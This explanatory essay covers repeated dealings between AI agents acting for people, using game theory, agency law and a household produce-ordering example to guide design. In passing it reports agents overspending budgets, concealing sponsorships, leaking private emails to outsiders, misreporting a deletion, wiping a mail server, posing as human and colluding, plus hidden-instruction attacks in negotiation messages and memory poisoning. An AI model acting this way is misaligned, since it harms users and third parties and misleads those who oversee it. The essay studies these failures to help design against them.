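# Designing long-term repeated interactions between software agents that act for people

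## Why repeated dealings between agents need design

A software agent that acts for a person is a program with a task, such as buying, selling or scheduling, and enough authority to complete it, which might include access to an account or permission to accept a price. Most of these agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. When both sides of a deal use agents, the two programs can negotiate and settle without anyone reading the exchange. Many such dealings will recur between the same two parties. Game theorists have studied since the 1950s how repetition changes the way parties behave when their interests partly conflict.

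For example, a household might buy its fruit and vegetables from one supplier. Every Monday the household's purchasing agent orders a box, the supplier's agent confirms a price and grade, and the box arrives on Tuesday. The household is the *user*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts (lawyers and economists say "principal"). The household's *counterparty* is the supplier and its agent together. A *violation* is conduct that breaks an agreement or a shared expectation, intentionally or not. If the supplier's agent confirms first-grade tomatoes and the warehouse packs second-grade ones, that is a violation even if the cause was a mislabelled crate.

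Few people let software agents buy for them yet. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let one make a purchase on its own. Long commercial relationships between agents are therefore rare, so designers have to start from theory.

### One round: the prisoner's dilemma

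Every week each side can gain at the other's expense. The supplier can pack cheaper produce than its agent confirmed. The household's agent settles the invoice when the box leaves the warehouse, before anyone opens it, and it can deduct money for breakages in last week's box that never happened. Suppose the results are worth the following points, with the household's points first:

| | Supplier packs the agreed grade | Supplier packs a cheaper grade |
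|---|---|---|
| **Household pays in full** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Household deducts falsely** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier packs the agreed grade, the household gets 5 points by deducting and 3 by paying in full. If the supplier packs the cheaper grade, the household gets 1 by deducting and 0 by paying in full. The household does better by deducting in both cases. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so it does better by packing the cheaper grade whether or not the household deducts. Each side, acting in its own interest, cheats, and each gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

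This is the prisoner's dilemma. Paying in full and packing the agreed grade are the cooperative actions. The other two actions are *defection*, which means gaining at the other player's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The dilemma depends only on the ranking of the four payoffs. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a convention that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in 1984.

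Monday's confirmation does not protect the household, because nothing in the table penalizes a broken promise. An enforceable contract would, but a court case over a box of tomatoes costs more than the tomatoes, and many dealings between agents will be about that size.

### Many rounds: the discount factor and grim trigger

Next Monday, the household's agent can take last Tuesday's box into account. The bluntest rule for doing this is *grim trigger*, under which an agent cooperates until its counterparty defects once, then defects in every later round. The mathematician John Nash described this rule in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. He noted that two players who both follow it are in equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, meaning neither can gain by switching to another rule while the other player keeps following this one.

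Whether that holds depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It can represent impatience or the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same for both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second reading is easier for the weekly box. A δ of 0.9 means that after each delivery there is a 90% chance of another, so the relationship lasts ten deliveries on average.

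Now compare two plans for a supplier whose customer follows grim trigger. If the supplier always cooperates, it earns 3 every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it earns 5 once. From then on the household defects, the supplier's best reply is to defect as well, and it earns 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

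δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round when it defects, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the payoff under punishment. At δ = 0.9, honest supply is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, honest supply is worth 5 points and cheating about 5.7, so the supplier cheats at once.

The same arithmetic shows that future business can deter cheating only when the gain from cheating is small enough. At δ = 0.9, cheating reduces the value of the supplier's future dealings from 27 points under continued cooperation to 9 under continued punishment, a loss of 18. Cheating in an ordinary week gains only 2 points, so the supplier does better by staying honest. But if the household orders catering for a wedding, and cheating on that order gains more than 18 points, the supplier does better by cheating, even after ten years of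 honest dealing.

All of this depends on the contract having no known end. Suppose both sides know that it stops after 52 weekly boxes. Nobody can punish a defection in week 52, so both defict then. Since both will defect in week 52 whatever happens in week 51, they have no reason to cooperate in week 51 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. In practice, people in long games of known length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. The argument also rests on an unrealistic assumption, that each player is certain the other is rational and certain that the other is equally certain. Even a slight doubt can make cooperation worthwhile for a time. A contract that renews by default easily avoids the problem, because it has no last week that both sides know in advance.

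### What the folk theorem permits

A δ above 0.5 makes steady cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who defect every week are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

According to the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than it could guarantee itself no matter how the other side played. In this game, that guaranteed amount is 1 point a round. Full cooperation gives each player more than that, but so do cooperation half the time and some arrangements that no household would agree to.

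In one equilibrium, the household always pays in full, while the supplier packs the agreed grade one week and rubbish the next. Both sides respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting permanently. The supplier averages 4 points a week and the household 1.5. At δ = 0.9, neither side can do better by breaking the pattern alone, because the household would then get 1 point a week permanently. A purchasing agent that correctly maximises its user's points against this supplier will therefore keep paying for bad boxes.

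Repeated dealings give the two sides a way to enforce conduct, but leave open which conduct they enforce. Someone has to choose what conduct an agent expects at the start and what it treats as a violation, because these choices largely determine which equilibrium its user ends up in.

### Replaceable partners and serial defectors

Grim trigger also works only if the defector stays to be punished. Suppose instead that the supplier can drop a household after one bad box, find another the following week, and start again with a customer who knows nothing about the bad box. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such players "serial defectors". If every new customer begins by cooperating, a serial defector earns 5 a round and an honest supplier earns 3. Their totals are 5 / (1 − δ) and 3 / (1 − δ), so the serial defector earns more at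 every value of δ. The 0.5 threshold therefore no longer applies, and patience gives the supplier no reason to cooperate, even if every household in town follows grim trigger exactly.

Harsher punishment does not help either. Berker and Conitzer observe that when agents can leave freely, the harshest punishment a victim can impose is ending the relationship, because a partner who faces anything worse will leave.

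The 5 points depend on a supply of trusting strangers and on quick replacement. As serial defectors multiply, they meet each other more often, and then they earn 1. If a defector spends one idle week earning nothing after each bad box, its average falls to 2.5, and honest supply wins again for any supplier with a δ of at least two thirds. People in business often lose such weeks to finding customers, opening accounts and getting on to approved lists, but software can remove most of these delays. Berker and Conitzer add that AI agents, such as trading bots, might hide their identity more easily than human players can. A designer can restore some of the delay with an *opening phase* of low-stakes rounds that every newcomer has to complete, or make the defector's past visible through *reputation*, an estimate of conduct drawn from what others report.

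### When the players are software acting for people

In the textbook game one player chooses the action, receives the payoff and sees what the other side did. With agents these come apart.

When a purchasing agent buys bad tomatoes, the household bears the loss, and the agent has an incentive to protect the household only so far as its designer has built one in. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had pairs of language models haggle over real products (electronics, vehicles, houses) for up to 30 rounds. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Some buyers exceeded the budget their user had set, and some paid more than the retail price stated in their instructions. Some sellers sold below cost. Buyers with generous budgets also settled early, although they had been told to get the lowest price. These models date from 2025 or earlier,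 and newer ones may make such mistakes less often, but the user would still bear the loss from each one, even if the other side were honest.

The user also sees little of how well an agent bargains. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let agents trade the real belongings of 69 employees for a week without anyone approving individual deals. In the market whose deals counted, the agents closed 186 of them, worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which chance decided whether a stronger or a weaker model represented each person. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. The same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $65 in one case and $38 in another. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost equally,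 at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The study was small, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered for a market that Anthropic did not make especially competitive, but it is a bit worrying that people missed the difference even in such a friendly setting.

Cooperation requires a higher δ when cheating takes longer to detect. Suppose the household's agent cannot judge tomatoes, and the household checks only every k-th box. A supplier that starts to cheat just after a check earns 5 in each of the k rounds before the punishment begins, so the condition for cooperation changes from δ ≥ 0.5 to δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a check every fourth week, δ has to be at least 0.84.

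Speed makes this worse. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, argue that agents transact at a speed and scale beyond human oversight, and that the results are harder to audit afterwards. Two agents that deal every hour complete 720 rounds between monthly checks, and δ then has to exceed 0.999. A δ that high is conceivable, because almost nothing is lost to impatience over an hour, but the chance that the relationship ends in any given hour must be less than one in a thousand. Checking more often is far easier than finding a counterparty that is almost certain to stay.

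An operator can also update an agent overnight or swap its underlying model without changing its name. In Anthropic's experiment, one person's agent ran under the same name on the stronger model in one market and the weaker model in another. Fifty weeks of good deliveries are therefore evidence about whatever made the decisions in those weeks, which may not be what makes them now. And when many households run copies of the same purchasing agent, a phrase that a supplier uses to talk one copy into accepting bad produce may well work on all of them.

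### The order of the design decisions

The calculation behind the 0.5 threshold rests on many assumptions, and a designer has to make them roughly true, starting with those the others depend on. The first step is to define the agent's role and its *mandate*, which is what the user has authorised it to do, promise, spend and disclose. Until these are clear, there is no agreement for anyone to break. Next, the agent needs a way to confirm that it is dealing with the same counterparty as last time, because otherwise its memory of past rounds is useless. Choosing how much to risk in the opening phase makes sense only after these two steps.

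Once dealings are under way, the agent has to keep a record that lets it judge whether a violation occurred before it responds. Grim trigger is a poor response wherever a mislabelled crate can set it off, so the designer needs milder ones that let the relationship survive. *Exit*, which means ending the relationship and looking for another counterparty, comes after those, because its value depends on the agent's other possible responses and on who else is available. Reputation comes next, because a report to others is only as reliable as the record and judgement behind it. The finished agent then needs testing over long runs of dealings, because a rule that looks sensible at first can fail many weeks later. The designer also needs to judge honestly how much of the evidence from games applies to real counterparties.

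## Decide what role the agent plays and what it may promise

The household's purchasing agent and the supplier's agent each work for one side of the weekly vegetable sale. A courier's agent may book the delivery slot, a marketplace's agent may have introduced the supplier, and another agent might rule on a complaint about the tomatoes. All of them may run on the same language model and write in the same friendly tone, so the household's agent cannot tell from the messages alone which of them have a duty to the household. Its designer has to decide its role before the first order and have it tell the other agents that role and ask for theirs.

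### Five roles and their duties

A *representative* acts for one user, as the purchasing agent does. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe such agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact directly. A *service provider* does a defined job for a fee, as the courier's agent does. A *broker* brings two sides together. A *mediator* helps two sides settle a dispute, and an *arbiter* decides it for them. Both have to be neutral. A *witness* or *rater* tells people who were not there what happened.

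| Role | Owes loyalty to | Must disclose | Example of a violation | Who may end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative** | Its user alone | To the user, anything that matters to the dealings, including its own mistakes. To the counterparty, whom it acts for and what it may promise | It takes a commission from the supplier | The user. The agent may do so only if the user has authorised it |
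| **Service provider** | Its own operator. It owes the customer the agreed service | Price, limits of the service, any failure to deliver it | It books a slot that the courier cannot serve | Either side, on the terms of their contract |
| **Broker** | Both sides, if both have agreed to share it | Who pays it, how much, and which offers it left out | It lists a supplier first for a secret fee | Either side can drop the broker and go on dealing with the other |
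| **Mediator or arbiter** | Neither side. It owes both a fair procedure | Any tie to either side. An arbiter also gives reasons | It hides the fact that the supplier pays for most of its work | Both sides together |
| **Witness or rater** | Whoever relies on the report | What it saw, what it only heard, and who pays it | It reports a box as sound without a look inside | Whoever commissioned it, although its past reports stand |

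The representative's duties to its user follow American agency law, and so does the rule that a broker with two clients needs the consent of both. The other entries, including what a representative tells the counterparty and when it may quit, are design choices that the parties should write into their own agreements. (What a rater gains by honest or dishonest reports is a matter for the section on reputation.)

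The role of arbiter needs the most preparation. If the household and the supplier use the same platform, its operator can settle their disputes. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that the more likely future is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A household and a supplier on different platforms should therefore name an arbiter in their first agreement, before either knows which of them will want one. Neither side should be able to dismiss the arbiter on its own during a dispute, because the side that expected to lose would do so.

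Roles are easy to confuse. Suppose a marketplace gives the household a free shopping assistant and charges suppliers for a high place in its list. The household thinks the assistant represents it, but the marketplace runs the assistant as a broker, and only the suppliers know this. An agent can also misstate its role without anyone intending it. In Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model had started playing the part of a human chatting online. This did no harm among colleagues who had all signed up for the experiment. But in a supply relationship that lasts for years, a counterparty might make allowances or extend credit because it believed it was dealing with a person.

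### What the law expects of an agent

Under American law, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that another is to act on their behalf, the other consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) sets out the duties this relationship creates, based on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts and legislatures widely treat as authoritative.

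If the household hires a person to place the Monday order, that buyer may do only what the household has authorised and must follow its lawful instructions. Loyalty means acting solely for the household, so the buyer may not take a secret commission from the supplier, and may not work for the supplier in the same sale unless both the household and the supplier consent. Confidentiality means never telling the supplier how much the household would have paid. The buyer must also tell the household anything it would want to know, such as a change in how the warehouse grades tomatoes, and work with the care and competence expected of others in the same job.

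In return, the household is bound by what the buyer agrees to. When an agent acts within its authority, the principal bears the consequences, including those of honest mistakes and of decisions the principal would have made differently. This is why limits on what an agent may promise matter. French law calls the arrangement a *mandat*. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, the Civil Code has governed it since 1804 and bars the agent from acting outside the mandate's terms. Clubic also notes the difficulty that an AI agent is not a person.

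### Why present systems fall short

Cheong and colleagues argue that software would fail as an agent in the legal sense even if a court were willing to treat it as one. They first argue that the law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas several parties share control over what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user who types the instructions. The user cannot see most of the others' influence, let alone change it.

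They then find failures in each duty. On loyalty, they cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 language models as shopping advisers under instructions that favoured sponsors. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also persuade an agent to act for them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that handed over 124 emails, which included bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. Another agent recognised that it should ask its owner first but complied without asking.

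Agents are no better at reporting back. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied told a researcher it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a memory file and still had them in its current session. An agent also failed to take care when it reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Cheong and colleagues add that a court has no profession whose ordinary standards it could use to decide what a careful AI agent would have done. They also cite negotiation experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which buyer agents disobeyed their users by going over budget.

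Their last argument is that the threat of liability cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no money, reputation or liberty to lose. Human agents stay loyal partly because they can lose these things. When an AI agent causes harm, it is also hard to prove which of the companies behind it was at fault.

Some of this will soon be out of date, as Cheong and colleagues concede. A newer model may keep to a budget or guard a mailbox better than the ones they cite. The problem of control will last longer, because a better model will still have just as many companies behind it. The argument about punishment is serious for a court but seems less damaging to repeated dealings. Grim trigger doesn't require the agent to fear punishment, because the household gets the bad tomatoes if the supplier stops cooperating, and it can replace the agent or change its instructions. But this works only if the household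 finds out, and reporting back is one of the duties that current systems perform badly. A designer who can fix only one of these weaknesses should probably fix reporting.

### Three kinds of provider

Someone still has to be responsible for the agent, most naturally the company that supplies it. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes three ways to arrange this, which the lawyer Diana Stern had set out and a workshop at Stanford Law School discussed in April 2025. A provider that acts as a *fiduciary* accepts a legal duty to put the user first. A *contractor* owes the user whatever a specific contract lists. A *technology provider* supplies a tool and leaves all the risk with the user.

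The difference is clearest when someone offers the provider money. Suppose a rival greengrocer offers to pay the company behind the purchasing agent 4% of every order the agent places with the greengrocer. A fiduciary would have to refuse, or tell the household and get its consent. A contractor could accept unless the contract forbade it, so the household should make sure the contract does. A technology provider could accept and say nothing, as long as its terms of service disclaimed enough responsibility.

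Consumer Reports suggests that the fiduciary model, though it is the most demanding for providers, could win them customers who want an agent they can trust. This seems optimistic. Participants in Project Deal could not tell when a weaker model had cost them money, and people are unlikely to pay extra for loyalty they cannot observe. The workshop's other proposal, independent audits and simulated tests of whether agents put their users first, would have to come before competition could help much. Until then, Cheong and colleagues want builders to say in the documentation if their product is not a fiduciary and owes the user no loyalty, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers.

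### How far instructions reach

Anthropic's two market experiments give some evidence about how a mandate affects what an agent does. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. The answers became the agent's standing instructions, and each agent got $100 to spend. A program then picked agents at random to take turns in a workplace chat channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

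Anthropic ran four such markets at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, but participants didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

Press reports give different figures for how much the stronger model was worth, apparently because Anthropic published two estimates. The larger, $3.64 an item, is based on 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. The smaller, $2.68, is the seller advantage given in the previous section. It is probably safer because it uses all 782 sales in the four markets and adjusts for the buyer's model. The mismatch was worst for buyers using Haiku. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from them, compared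 with $18.63 from buyers using Opus.

Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they were asked to rank everything they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, so it is weak evidence that people noticed a difference.

Instructions about negotiating style had little measurable effect. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and Anthropic found no significant advantage after adjusting for that. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard paid no less than others. Because there were only 69 people and they chose their own instructions, Anthropic could have missed a modest effect.

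Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, 201 people took part. Anthropic told half of the agents to be "ruthless" and the other half to see that everyone else got a book as well.

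Again the model mattered more than the instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, and agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. These scores need some caution because, according to Clubic, they rest on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. Participants had also ranked ten books themselves, and the agent's order matched theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, which may be fair. The company also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they acted for. Project Deal had the same weakness. One of its agents bought a participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

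A household therefore probably gains little by writing "negotiate hard" into its mandate, and would gain more by writing that nobody at home eats aubergines. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the researchers behind Project Swap suggest AI agents may need something like the licensing exams that brokers and advisers take, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A household can do a small test of that understanding before the first order by showing the agent ten pairs of boxes and having it predict which box in each pair the family would prefer. Six correct predictions mean little, because guessing gets at least six right 38% of the time. Guessing gets eight or more right only about 5% of the time.

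Neither experiment is evidence about long relationships. Project Deal was a one-week clear-out, and in Project Swap each person had a single book to give away. An agent in either market had little reason to protect its reputation with the other side after the trade.

### Loyalty to the user and goodwill towards a partner

A representative that deals with the same counterparty every week has a reason to be generous to it, which can conflict with its duty to the user. Human lawyers face a similar conflict, and that may be why Anthropic has sought their advice. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*, that the company was consulting law firms about norms for negotiation. The story relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the company wants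 to understand how lawyers represent a client and still honour a fair outcome. The summary says it is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge other AI systems without becoming ever more suspicious of them.

Sometimes generosity is simply good service to the user. Suppose the supplier asks the household's agent to overlook a short delivery that costs the household 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the household stands to lose as much as the supplier did in the earlier calculation if the relationship sours: 18 points, from 27 down to 9. Call p the amount by which the favour raises the chance that cooperation survives. The favour pays if

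18p > 2, or p > 0.11

so an improvement of more than 11 percentage points is enough.

Now suppose that the household could find an equally good supplier after one week without a box. Losing the present one would leave it with 24.3 points instead of 9. That is only 2.7 fewer than if it kept the supplier, so the same favour would have to raise the chance of keeping the supplier by 74 percentage points to be worthwhile. Forgiving the short delivery may therefore serve the user well in a village with one greengrocer but badly in a city with twenty. Nobody will know p precisely, but the calculation shows that before giving the agent an allowance for favours, a designer has to ask how much the user would lose by replacing the partner.

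An agent's generosity becomes a problem when the user gets nothing for it. Cheong and colleagues mention estate agents who favour buyers that promise future business, and lawyers who accommodate opposing counsel at their client's expense. In both cases the harm comes from the long relationship. The estate agent, for example, expects to deal with the buyer again but may never see the seller after the sale. Software has no career to advance, but Cheong and colleagues see a similar weakness in it. A language model reads the user's instructions and the counterparty's messages as one body of text, and its training rewards it for responding to requests in that text. After fifty weeks of orders, the supplier's agent may well have written more of that text than the household has.

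Counterparties can exploit this. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents got its opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages.

A purchasing agent can be pleasant as long as it needs authority for every concession that costs money. Realtid adds that, according to MIT Sloan, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better in Vaccaro's study than cold and ruthless ones. The cooperative agents in Project Swap had authority to make concessions from their instructions. They accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless agents and lost an average of only 0.02 points by it. Many people would choose that. One participant in Project Deal asked for something similar because the other side were his colleagues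 and he didn't want them to think he was a haggler. The user should make that choice, though, and the agent should report how much the user loses by it.

Two agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose a box arrives with crushed tomatoes, and neither agent can establish whether the damage happened at the warehouse or on the household's doorstep. They could settle the matter by both telling the courier's insurer that the driver dropped the box. Both users would benefit and the relationship would be stronger, but the courier would pay. This would count as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs leave out the courier.

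Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. Agents acting for different users may behave differently, but companies worry about collusion there too. Clubic reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority relayed companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. An agent's loyalty to its user offers no protection against this, because the users profit from the collusion. The agent's mandate therefore has to forbid such deals outright. Baronchelli also asks whether the people harmed by them could reach someone with the authority to put things right.

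### A mandate for the purchasing agent

Clubic and Realtid both describe one idea that Anthropic has reportedly explored, a document in which the user confirms by signature what the agent is to do and which rules it has to follow. For the household, whose usual box costs $40, such a document might contain these terms:

| Matter | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| **Task** | Order one box a week from the present supplier. No aubergines. One child has a celery allergy |
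| **Spending** | Pay up to $46 a box and $200 a calendar month |
| **Promises** | Commit to orders up to four weeks ahead. Promise no minimum spend and no exclusivity |
| **Disclosure** | Share the address, delivery times and allergy. Keep the spending limits and the allowance for concessions private |
| **Concessions** | Accept one substitute of the same grade per box. Forgive shortfalls of up to $4 a box and $12 a quarter |
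| **Refer back** | Ask about price rises above 10%, longer commitments, changed payment details, any benefit to the agent's provider, and anything these terms do not cover |
| **Third parties** | Make no false statement to anyone, and no deal that shifts a loss onto someone outside the sale |
| **No answer** | Repeat last week's order on last week's terms. If the supplier no longer offers those terms, order nothing |
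| **Exit** | Skip one week's order if necessary. Recommend an end to the arrangement, with reasons, but leave the decision to the household |
| **Report** | List each week what the agent ordered, paid, forgave and refused, and any instruction that its provider's rules overrode |

For example, suppose the supplier's agent quotes $43 on Monday and says it has only second-grade tomatoes this week. It offers free herbs to customers who commit to twelve weeks at the new price, and it asks the household to forget about a $3 lettuce missing from the last box.

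The $43 price is within the limit, and the rise from $40 is 7.5%, so the agent can accept it. It also warns the household now that in a month with five Tuesdays, the boxes would come to $215 and the last one would exceed the monthly limit. It may not accept second-grade tomatoes as a substitute, so it asks for first-grade courgettes instead. It commits to four weeks and passes the twelve-week offer to the household. The agent has forgiven $6 so far this quarter, so it can also forgive the $3 for the lettuce, which brings the total to $9. It tells the supplier's agent that this is a favour and lists it in its report.

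The household should also enforce the spending limits outside the model, because some buyers overspent in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A payment card can decline any charge that is above $46 or would take the month's total above $200, however persuasive the supplier's agent has been.

The supplier should see the lines about promises and exit, because it needs to know which commitments the household will stand behind. It should not see the allowance for concessions, because the supplier could then leave $4 of produce out of three boxes every quarter without any complaint from the agent. The quarterly cap limits that loss to $48 a year, out of about $2,080 for 52 boxes at $40. A household that finds this too much can lower the cap, and one that gets too many questions can raise the other limits. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same trade-off, writing that people who use agents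 weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved.

The household keeps the decision to exit because a mistake there does the most harm. Skipping an order lets the agent respond at once to a bad delivery, and the household loses one week's box, worth 3 points. If the household needlessly breaks with a good supplier and has no other to turn to, it could lose 18 points, and it may know better than its agent whether it has another.

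## Establish that the counterparty is the same one over time

After fifty good boxes from one supplier, a household can predict what the next box will be like, and the supplier has a reason to stay honest because it has a customer worth keeping. The prediction is reliable only if whatever makes the supplier's decisions stays roughly the same. The reason to be honest hardly depends on which model the supplier uses, but whoever would gain from a bad box must also be the one who would lose the customer.

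### What lies behind a name

| What may persist | What it means for the household | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Name or account** | Which record to look up | The supplier sells the account, or a thief takes it over |
| **Responsible firm** | Who pays for a bad box | The owner sells the business and the buyer keeps the name |
| **Model** | How the agent tends to decide | The operator or the model's provider updates it overnight |
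| **Instructions** | What the agent tries to achieve | The operator edits a few lines of text |
| **Memory** | Which promises the agent knows about | The operator wipes it, or an outsider plants a false entry |
| **Tools** | Whether the agent can check stock, set prices or refund money | The operator grants or withdraws access |

A change of owner often leaves a trace in a public register. The household may never hear of the others.

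When operators replace a model, they usually load the same persona, memory and rules into the new one and expect the agent to behave as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation with three models from different developers. Each model got the same description of itself as an office assistant that never bends the rules, and three memories of refusing to cut corners. The researchers asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a case from one of 12 regulated fields, sometimes with a deadline or an impatient manager, and challenged its answer.

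Over 5,760 runs, every model promised to follow the rules. Their decisions under pressure differed significantly between some pairs and hardly at all between others. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant and had almost no effect on the other two. Another language model did the scoring, and following office rules is quite different from selling tomatoes. Still, if the supplier's agent replies "same terms as always" after an update, the household learns very little from the reply and has to inspect the boxes.

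An agent can also lose its identity while its model stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator puts before a conversation. When the prompt no longer included the agent's persona, the agent went back to the model's default ("I'm Claude, an AI assistant") on the second turn. Fifteen turns in the old persona did not prevent this. Nine of the 37 replies from agents that had reverted would have passed unnoticed, mostly because they were bare acknowledgements. Much of what two trading agents send each other is also bare acknowledgements, so a counterparty could miss the change.

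*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can survive a change of model because its continuity lies in its identity, memory and code, together with a rule for who may authorise a successor. The paper accepts that the model still shapes current behaviour, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the supplier changes models in March, the household should still hold it to what it promised in February, but inspect the next few boxes as if they came from someone new.

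### Can an agent have a reputation at all?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that language-model agents cannot support a reputation among strangers. Much of their argument also applies to the household's own records.

Hu and colleagues set out eight conditions that a reputation needs to work. Three concern the party with the reputation, which has to keep one identity, behave fairly consistently over time, and find it hard to get a new identity. Three more concern its dealings: the same parties have to meet repeatedly, they and their community have to remember what happened, and others have to be able to observe it. The last two concern punishment. A bad record has to hurt its owner, and others have to learn from seeing that. Hu and colleagues say that people meet these conditions more or less automatically because a person has one body, which lasts, can suffer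 and can't be copied.

Language-model agents, they argue, have four features that break the conditions:

- **Replaceable parts.** An agent consists of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and its operator can change any of them while the name stays the same.
- **A changeable persona.** The agent's character comes from training and instructions. It can drift in ordinary use, and an operator can rewrite it.
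- **Detachable memory.** A model's internal parameters do not change while it works, so whatever it learns from a punishment sits in a separate store that someone can wipe or corrupt. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, outsiders planted false memories 98.2% of the time through ordinary queries.
- **Free copies.** An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one within seconds.

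The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Hu and colleagues compare an agent's rating to a credit score for someone with the disorder, because the name stays the same but what acts under it may change. Courts have never agreed on how to assign responsibility in such cases, even though the personality states share a body, which an agent does not have.

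These features give a dishonest operator several ways to mislead others about an agent's record. It can run a cheaper model under a well-rated name, or drop a name with a bad record and register another. It can also copy a trusted agent, alter the copy, and use the resemblance to gain trust.

Hu and colleagues propose supervising agents instead of trusting them. They would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and cancel its reputation. Monitoring software would compare the agent's actions with its declared specification, and restrict or stop the agent when they diverge. They acknowledge that how fine-grained the tie between identity and configuration should be is an open question. Under the strictest version, the supplier's agent would lose its reputation every Tuesday,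 because recording a delivery changes its memory.

All of this concerns a record that follows the agent. The household could keep its record on the supplier's company instead, and then most of the conditions look rather different:

| Condition | Hu and colleagues' objection | If a liable firm owns the record |
|---|---|---|
| **One identity** | The name stays while the parts change | Holds as long as the firm exists |
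| **Steady behaviour** | Personas drift and updates alter conduct | Still doubtful after each update |
| **Costly new identity** | A new agent costs almost nothing | Holds for an established firm, fails for a shell company |
| **Repeated dealings** | A different agent may turn up each time | Holds |
| **Memory** | Someone can wipe or corrupt it | Holds if the firm keeps proper books |
| **Observable conduct** | An agent may behave well only under observation | Still doubtful |
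| **Punishment that hurts** | An agent feels no loss | Holds, because the firm loses money |
| **Lessons for others** | Agents do not learn from each other's punishment | Holds, because other firms can see what happened |

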